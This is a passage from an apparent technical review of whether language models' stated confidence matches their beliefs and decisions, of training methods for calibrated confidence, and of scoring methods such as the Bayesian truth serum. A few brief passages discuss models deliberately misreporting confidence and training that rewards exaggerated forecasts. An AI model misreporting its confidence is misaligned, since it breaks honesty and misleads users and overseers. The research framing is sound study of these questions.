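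The researchers then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also worked on kinds of decisions and subjects that the researchers had left out when fitting their formula.

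Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the hidden number. This is compatible with the failures Yamin and colleagues found, because a report can follow a belief closely and still omit something that affects decisions. The researchers also stopped models partway through reasoning and collected several continuations from the same point. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so a probability and a decision from separate conversations may reflect different beliefs, each sincere when expressed.

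### When wrong answers cost more

The decision to answer a question or abstain is simpler to study because the researcher can set the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called RiskEval. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer carries a penalty that ranges from 0.1 to 100 points. As with exam penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and 99% confident when it is 100.

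The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores so that large penalties wouldn't dominate the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's decisions | Score if a program applies the best rule to the stated confidence |
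|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, a model that is 51% confident has an expected loss of about 4.4 points when it answers. GPT-5-nano usually answered anyway. A simple program that read the model's stated confidence and abstained when that confidence was too low would have avoided nearly all the loss.

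A model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat all four, so the last column is less encouraging than it looks. Stated confidence helped mainly by making the program abstain more often. It was too high to identify which answers were worth the risk.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Sincere reports should stay the same, since the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty, though Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of cost-awareness. The models failed in their decisions instead, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

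Other experiments did get models to change how often they abstained. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher. GPT-4o was too cautious. Even when its confidence (measured from token probabilities) was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

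One possible reason for the difference is that these models were given the threshold directly, while RiskEval's had to work it out from the penalty. The wording of the prompt also matters. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. RiskEval therefore shows that people shouldn't expect a model to become more careful just because they have described the stakes, but it doesn't show that models can't act on their confidence.

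### Wrong beliefs and wrong use of beliefs

A model can make a bad decision because its probability is wrong or because it uses a correct probability badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues separated these two causes in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) by using problems with a known true probability and stated costs.

Suppose the true chance of severe hail is 40%, and the loss is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed storm. The expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for issuing a warning and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for staying silent, so the forecaster should warn. If a model states a 10% chance, acting on that probability means staying silent, which adds 2.0 to the expected loss. Sun and colleagues call this increase the belief loss. The rest of the loss, which they call the optimization residual, is the difference in expected loss between what the model does and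 what its stated probability implies it should do.

| Stated chance | Action | Belief loss | Loss from not following the stated chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stays silent | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | Warns | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 40% | Stays silent | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the middle row, the model makes the best decision, but the probability it stated can't be the reason for that decision. To compare problems with different possible losses, Sun and colleagues divide each loss by the problem's largest possible loss, which is 8 here.

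They first asked current models to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case from tables of past cases. With five features per case, GPT-5.5's total loss was 0.034 without reasoning and 0.021 with medium reasoning. Belief loss was about the same (0.015 and 0.017), and almost all the improvement came from decisions that fitted the stated probabilities better. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning, but without reasoning only 87 to 90% of its choices fitted the probability.

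Sun and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with four different rewards. The table lists the changes in its losses on a hail-warning task, where negative numbers are improvements. The model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations for the first three columns, and in the same conversation, probability first, for the last.

| Reward for | Belief loss | Loss from not following the stated chance | Total, separate | Total, same conversation |
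|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each of these, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then decisions that fit them | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training with a reward for accurate probabilities made the stated probabilities much more accurate but barely improved the decisions. The share of decisions that fitted the stated probability fell by 16 percentage points, so the reports became less sincere on this task. On a task with tables of past cases, however, the same reward raised that share by about 10 points.

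Rewarding the model for good decisions improved its decisions a great deal but barely changed the probabilities it stated. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model had to state a probability before deciding. Sun and colleagues suggest that it had learned to decide directly from the evidence.

The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising, because this training explicitly rewarded decisions that fitted the stated probability, yet in separate conversations the share that fitted fell by 33 points. The model seems to have learned to follow a number it could see in the conversation rather than to base both answers on the same belief. Someone who wants a model's decision to rest on its probability should therefore ask for the probability first, in the same conversation, although this can't correct a wrong probability.

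### How a model computes its stated confidence

As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that researchers fit to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running. For example, they can add the average difference between activations for confident and unconfident answers and see whether the output changes.

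In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used these methods to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked. They worked mostly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In their prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the request for a confidence rating came later. Such a model processes text from left to right, so the request cannot affect its activations at the line break.

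Steering at the line break still changed the rating, which suggests that the model had already computed its confidence there. In another experiment, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. This lowered the second question's rating, although the question and its answer stayed the same. Copying from another question with a high rating did not lower it.

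Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the model from drawing directly on parts of the earlier text when it was about to write its rating. Blocking the question and answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking the line break after the answer changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as blocking an irrelevant token. The model therefore seems to compute its confidence while processing the answer, store it just afterwards and retrieve it when asked. The researchers think this is the main mechanism, but probably not the only one.

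Activations at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on token probabilities. The stored signal therefore contains information beyond the token probabilities, which helps to explain why stated confidence so often disagrees with them.

### Confidence or commitment

Steering can also change whether a model answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and it abstained 28% of the time. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

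One weakness of this experiment is that the steering direction may partly represent abstaining itself, because the researchers found it by comparing questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with questions on which the two were closer. If so, it is unsurprising that steering changed how often the model abstained.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) avoided this by recording activations before the prompt mentioned abstaining. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and decided whether to show each one to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities had no such gap on average.

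The gap between how well a model's ratings predict its decisions and how well they predict correctness proves little on its own, because a model that acts on the probabilities it states should have one. If a perfectly calibrated model shows exactly the answers it rates above 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers rated 90% are wrong.

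For the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran examined the part of stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't predict. When the models rated their confidence on a worded scale, this part still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as the model's readiness to stand by its answer than as an estimate of whether the answer is right.

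The models may instead sincerely hold mistaken beliefs. Someone with strong but baseless hunches would state high confidence, act on it and be right no more often than anyone else. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence. Either way, the result suggests that the confidence models state reflects what they believe better than it predicts whether they are right.

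Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Just after the answer, one probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles, so moving along one left the other almost unchanged. Steering along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part shared with token probabilities, changed how often the model abstained. Lowering confidence had a clear effect, while raising it had a smaller one, possibly because the model abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with.

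In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) also found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence in three open models. They used a probe to read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then steered the stated number towards it, which substantially improved calibration. The models therefore held information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. They also found that calibration got worse when a model reasoned through a problem and stated its confidence in the same reply. Reasoning did help GPT-5.5 in Sun and colleagues' test, but it improved the model's decisions, not its probabilities.

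### Where behaviour and activations disagree

Information that can be read from a model doesn't always affect what the model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the open model gpt-oss-20b on a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, a probe could detect with 100% accuracy whether the model was carrying the key. Yet the model often made bad moves. In three failures the paper describes, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway.

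Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to what its apparent beliefs implied, even though probes recovered those beliefs less accurately afterwards. To measure this, Okcu and colleagues had to infer how much the model valued each position. The measurement is rough, because their estimates predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Editing the model's activations gave them little control over its next move, but inserting reasoning text from another decision had a much larger effect.

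These results may differ from the steering results because the tasks differ. Abstaining after a short answer is a single choice, and the activations just before it may largely determine it. A model that reasons at length before acting can rely on what it has written, so a small edit to its activations may have less effect.

Models' decisions and activations both indicate that the stated probability leaves out some of what drives their choices. In Gemma 4, the probe predicted abstention better than stated confidence and token probabilities combined, with an AUROC about 0.12 higher. The failures on Yamin and colleagues' first test are evidence of the same gap in models' decisions.

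The findings seem to conflict about what stated confidence leaves out. In the medical tasks, the models' actions revealed information about the truth that their stated confidence did not. In Kumaran's study, the part of stated confidence that went beyond token probabilities was related to commitment, not truth. Both findings could be right if decisions draw on both token probabilities and stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that each helped to predict abstention in all four models they studied, and that token probabilities were better at identifying correct answers. A decision that uses both would therefore reveal more about the truth than stated confidence alone, even if part of stated confidence is unrelated to the truth.

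A similar explanation can reconcile RiskEval with the steering experiments. A model may abstain when it is least confident, yet not require more confidence before answering when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

Probes of a model's activations may not reliably catch the deliberate misreporting that tests of behaviour can miss. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers usually fit probes with labels from outside the model, such as which answers are correct. A probe may therefore pick up evidence that the model never turned into a belief. Also, none of these experiments gave a model a reason to misstate its confidence. A useful test would reward a model for stating high confidence and then examine its activations just after each answer. If its stated confidence rose while those activations and its decisions stayed the same, the model would be misreporting. If all three changed together,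 training would have changed the belief as well as the report.

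## Training models to state calibrated probabilities

Many chat models have been trained in ways that favour high stated confidence, although their developers probably didn't intend this. More recently, researchers have tried rewarding calibrated confidence instead.

### What ordinary training does to confidence

When developers train a chat model on human feedback, a reward model scores its replies in place of human raters. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects these scores. They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and added random confidence ratings. In some tests, they compared two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence rating of 7 to 10 and the other with a rating of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even when the reply was the worse of its pair.

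Leng and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B before and after ordinary training on human preferences, using six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, although they describe calibration as worse after training. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257.

This happened because accuracy on those problems rose from 55% to 74%. The sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average stated confidence when a model is overconfident, went from 98.5% to 99.6% on the mathematics problems and rose in all twelve comparisons. Training on human preferences seems to have made the model slightly more confident and usually more accurate, with accuracy rising more than confidence on most tests. With Mistral 7B, where accuracy changed less, ECE mostly rose a little.

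The best-known evidence of harm is the calibration plot in the 2023 GPT-4 report. That plot used the token probabilities of multiple-choice options, which are a different quantity from the one Leng and colleagues measured.

They tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. The other keeps the reward model and adds a term to the reward:

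2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Both repairs reduced ECE on most tests, but neither rewards a model most for stating 70% when it has a 70% chance of being right. The added term is linear in stated confidence, so stating 100% earns the most whenever the expected reward is above average. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) later used trivia questions to test models trained in these two ways. The models' ECEs were 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the 0.346 of a Llama model with neither repair.

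Training on correctness alone has a similar effect. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs, and gave it one point for each right answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But with 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, the trained model must have stated almost complete certainty for nearly every answer. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

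### An algorithm that exaggerates forecasts

The training algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward is strictly proper. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, the model writes a group of replies to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes replies with positive results more likely.

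The division causes the problem. Suppose the reward is the log score and an event has an 80% chance of happening. Half the replies in a group state 80%, and the other half state 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for 80% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90% | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (80% of the time) | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.12 | +2 |
| Event doesn't happen (20%) | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −2 |
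| Average | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.04 | +1.2 |

Before the division, the honest report scores better on average. The division makes every gap between scores the same size, so scoring slightly better counts as much as scoring much worse. Since the event usually happens, the exaggerated report usually scores better, and training pushes the model towards it. Contests that award a prize only to the best forecast distort reports for much the same reason.

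Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in a simulation with known probabilities, where GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest options. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing one gene in a cell would strongly affect the activity of others. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 when they removed the division by the standard deviation. Two other common algorithms did about as well as the modified version. Accuracy was 67 or 68% in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the problem.

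The argument applies when all the replies in a group are scored against the same outcome, as they are in forecasting. When a model answers a question, some replies in the group may be right and others wrong, and the effect should then be weaker. It could still matter on questions where the model gives the same answer every time.

### Rewards and losses for calibration

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Training repeats these steps:

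1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty, and its confidence in the answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the reference answer.
3. The reply earns a point if the answer is right, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence.
4. A modified version of GRPO makes the better replies in each group more likely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs, but they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Its AUROC, which measures how well the stated probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.69.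 On mathematics, ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after training on correctness alone.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to judge whether the answers were right had an ECE of 0.07, but using it means running two models.

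Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, trains only the model's stated confidence. The model answers a question, and the researchers hold that answer fixed while the model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, with confidence kept just short of 0% and 100%. Since the reward affects only the rating, it doesn't encourage the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

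On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The method worked less well on other models, with ECE falling from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B.

ConfTuner does without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then read the probability it gives to each confidence figure from 0 to 100. The loss is the average of the Brier penalties for those figures, weighted by their probabilities:

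loss = Σ qᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability of writing the figure *i*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model writes "90" with probability 0.8 and "40" with probability 0.2, and its answer is wrong. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.68. Training can lower it by moving probability from "90" to "40". Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the figure closest to its real chance of being right.

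ConfTuner needs only one answer to each of 2,000 HotpotQA questions, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. ConfTuner also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Across five sets of questions, its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. A small trained model can therefore supply confidence figures for a commercial model that users can't retrain.

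### What calibration costs in accuracy

Damani and colleagues' proof implies that the best possible model under RLCR loses no accuracy, but an actual training run may stop well short of it. In their experiments, RLCR was 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points less accurate than training on correctness alone. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, training Qwen3-8B three times with each method. The models trained with RLCR solved 68.2% of mathematics problems and 55.3% of programming problems, compared with 70.6% and 58.1% for those trained on correctness alone.

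Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its accuracy on mathematics was 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B the loss was only 0.6 points. RLCR usually seems to lower accuracy by a point or two, and occasionally by much more.

Lee and Lee's own method recovers part of the loss. The model rates its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Training penalizes it for giving different ratings when the answer is right, and for rating its reasoning highly when the answer is wrong. The Llama model's accuracy rose to 56.7%, and its ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

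However, the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 58%. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from generally lower confidence, which helps when a model is overconfident. AUROC on the unfamiliar questions stayed at 0.64, which fits this explanation.

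### Why the right reward can fail to teach

A reward can affect only the replies that a model produces, so if a model never states 40%, training can't reinforce that answer even when it would receive a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports results from three open models before any calibration training, with ten replies to each mathematics question. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

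The paper also works out how strongly training changes each figure's probability. The model has an internal score for every figure it might write, and a higher score makes the figure more likely. For a given kind of question, the push that training gives to a figure's score is

push = probability of the figure × (its expected reward − the model's average reward)

Training gives only a weak push to a figure that the model rarely states, however good that figure is. If the model states one figure with probability 1 − ε, the sizes of the pushes on all figures add up to at most 2ε under the Brier reward. For a model that states 95% in 99 of 100 samples, ε is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02.

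Suppose this model has a 40% chance of being right, but states 95% in 99 samples out of 100 and 40% in the other. The expected Brier reward is −0.24 for stating 40% and −0.54 for stating 95%, yet the push on each figure is only about 0.003. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

Sampling makes this worse. Fan and colleagues used groups of eight replies, and there is a 92% chance that all eight would state 95%, leaving no evidence about any other figure. This limit applies only to a single training step, so a model could still move slowly away from 95%, and the push towards a better figure grows as that figure becomes more common.

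ConfTuner avoids the sampling problem because it calculates the loss for every figure at once. But when its loss is differentiated, the push on each figure is still multiplied by that figure's probability. If Qwen2.5-7B started with nearly all its probability on one or two high figures, that might explain why ConfTuner helped it so little, although Li and colleagues don't test this.

*Pitfalls* trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly changed how often it stated each of a few common confidence values, which can correct its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. The training curve may make the result look worse than it was, since AUROC on the mathematics tests was 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the untrained one. Still, the model's confidence adjusted poorly to difficulty. Between an easier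 and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

### Teaching low confidence first

One solution is to teach the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. The same paper introduces a method for this called CalibSFT:

1. For each training question, the model writes 50 replies, and a program checks which are right.
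2. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the targets are 80% for the right replies and 30% for the wrong ones.
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of replies for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model always or never solves many of the questions.
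4. The model learns to write the target confidence for every reply, but it learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones. This teaches it low confidence without teaching it to copy mistakes.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. With RLCR on Qwen3-8B, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on unfamiliar subjects. It also raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on unfamiliar subjects. CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination with all five RL methods tested, including Rewarding Doubt, without lowering average accuracy.

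On unfamiliar subjects, CalibSFT alone reduced ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The supervised stage seems to teach the model to state lower probabilities, while reinforcement learning teaches it more about when to do so.

The choice of examples can ruin this kind of supervised training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence implied by ten sampled answers. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set its target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, which was meant to keep false answers out of the training data.

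AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Almost every remaining example had a target near 95%, so the model learned to write 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter, a change that was not in the registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the improvement depended on the targets. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but the probabilities it stated were poorly calibrated. It stated only 5% or 95%, and about 22% of the answers it marked 5% were right, as were 77% of those it marked 95%, so ECE was roughly 0.18. The targets probably encouraged these extremes, because the model had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions. Accuracy was again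 about 7.5 points lower than before training.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the model's confidence, so the model doesn't write a number. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly after every reply. On mathematics, a user who wants to act only on answers above a confidence cut-off could choose among 372 distinct cut-offs with CREDO, compared with 15 with RLCR.

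When Fan and colleagues trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics, expected calibration error was 0.117 for CREDO and 0.170 for RLCR. CREDO's drawback is that its confidence estimate doesn't appear in the model's text, so the provider has to display it.

Part of this benefit is available without new training. Fan and colleagues took models trained by other methods and replaced the single figure each model wrote with an average calculated from the probabilities it assigned to digits. This improved AUROC in every case, but the models were still less well calibrated than CREDO.

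### How well the training carries over

Calibration training is more useful if it works on subjects outside the training data. The table shows ECE before and after training in several of these experiments.

| Training | Model | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR on mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
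| RLCR on mathematics (Lee and Lee) | Llama 8B | 0.63 → 0.29 | 0.44 → 0.28 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, on mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt on trivia | Llama 3 8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | Medicine: 0.45 → 0.11; common sense: 0.28 → 0.29 |
| ConfTuner on HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |

Training nearly always helps on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining errors are large. Anyone who uses a trained model on a new subject still needs to check it on questions from that subject with known answers.

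Averages can also hide contradictions between a model's confidence estimates. Damani and colleagues had their model answer the same question several times and added up its confidence in each different answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions it was higher, but still lower than for the model trained on correctness alone.

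Similarly, people trained with feedback improved quickly, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other tasks. The clearest difference is that Rewarding Doubt greatly improved discrimination, while Stone and Opel's feedback did not.

A likely reason is that models begin with information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. Before any training, Cacioli could use Gemma's activations to predict whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 using its stated confidence. Training can teach a model to use that information when it states a probability. A person whose stated confidence already reflects most of what they know about their own accuracy would have less to gain from training.

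All of these experiments trained open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models but lacked the computing power to test it. There is little public evidence about the leading commercial models, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent releases. Larger models may well have the same exploration problem. Dai and Wang observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro habitually states 100, which suggests that reinforcement learning on that model might also produce too few low figures to learn from.

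## Scoring judgments when nobody knows the answer

Training a model to state calibrated probabilities normally requires known answers, but many of the questions people ask experts don't have them. If a government rejects a policy, nobody finds out what the policy would have done, and everyone who could be paid for a forecast about the year 2200 will be dead before it can be checked. Promising to pay later can even make reports worse. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an expert who estimates the chance that a company will go bankrupt next quarter. If that company pays for accuracy only after the quarter ends, the expert earns the most by stating 0%, because a bankrupt company won't pay.

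When an answer is expensive to find, an occasional check is enough. Suppose a funder asks an expert how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, but can afford to repeat only one. The funder picks one at random and scores the expert's report on it with a proper scoring rule. Random selection cuts the expected score of every possible report to a tenth. This doesn't change which report is best, so the expert should be honest about all ten.

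When nobody can check a forecaster's answers against the truth, one can look for contradictions among them, but consistent answers may still be wrong or dishonest. The other option is to compare the forecaster's answers with other people's.

### Rewarding agreement

The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 for a computer game in which two players label the same picture. The scheme encourages players to guess what their partner will write. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", since the partner probably doesn't know the species.

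Scoring people against a panel's combined estimate reduces this problem if they expect the panel to be close to the truth. Lehmann describes a 2021 trial in which Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make ten forecasts. The researchers told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting what superforecasters had said. These people were more accurate than those with no incentive, and about as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes. The result supports using a strong panel as the reference. It is weaker evidence about two ordinary groups scoring each other, since neither has much reason to trust the other's estimate.

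### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, takes away the advantage of popular answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each possible answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean.

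Suppose 100 engineers judge whether a dam would survive a flood worse than any on record. They all start out believing that either 10% or 40% of engineers will conclude the dam would fail, and that the two figures are equally likely. An engineer who concludes that the dam would fail treats this as evidence for the higher figure and raises its probability from 50% to 80%. That engineer then predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% will answer "fail". An engineer who concludes that the dam would survive lowers the probability of the higher figure to 40% and predicts that 22% will answer "fail".

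Forty engineers answer "fail" and 60 answer "survive". Their average predictions of how common each answer would be were 26.2% for "fail" and 73.0% for "survive". "Fail" therefore scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.262) = 0.42, and "survive" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.730) = −0.20. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than the engineers expected.

No engineer knows in advance which answer will win, but each has a better expected score for the honest answer:

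| Engineer's real view | Expected score for "fail" | Expected score for "survive" |
|---|---|---|
| The dam would fail | **0.17** | −0.12 |
| The dam would survive | −0.33 | **0.02** |

People who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do, so they expect it to turn out more common than the group predicts on average.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is the negative of the relative entropy between the actual and predicted shares, so a perfect prediction scores zero. The engineers who predicted 34% lose 0.01, and those who predicted 22% lose 0.08.

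The argument assumes that respondents share a starting belief. Someone who thinks their own view is unusually rare might do better by hiding it, and Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ a great deal in published data. The argument also requires many respondents, so that one person's answer barely changes the shares. The number needed depends on the starting beliefs, which the organizer doesn't know. Honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too, and a group that colludes can score at least as well as one that answers honestly.

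Even if all of this holds, the serum rewards sincerity rather than accuracy. The dam might survive even though "fail" scored highest. The serum also needs a fixed list of answers, so it can score a freely stated probability only if the organizer first divides the scale into bands.

Most human trials of the Bayesian truth serum have tested a simpler method, in which researchers tell participants that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain the formula. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure was 47%. The assurance works, but it isn't strictly true, because honesty is sure to earn the most only if everyone else is honest too, which the organizer can't guarantee.

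In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people saw their scores without any assurance. They claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so the score itself may have some effect. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general kind and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of them for practical use.

### Peer prediction

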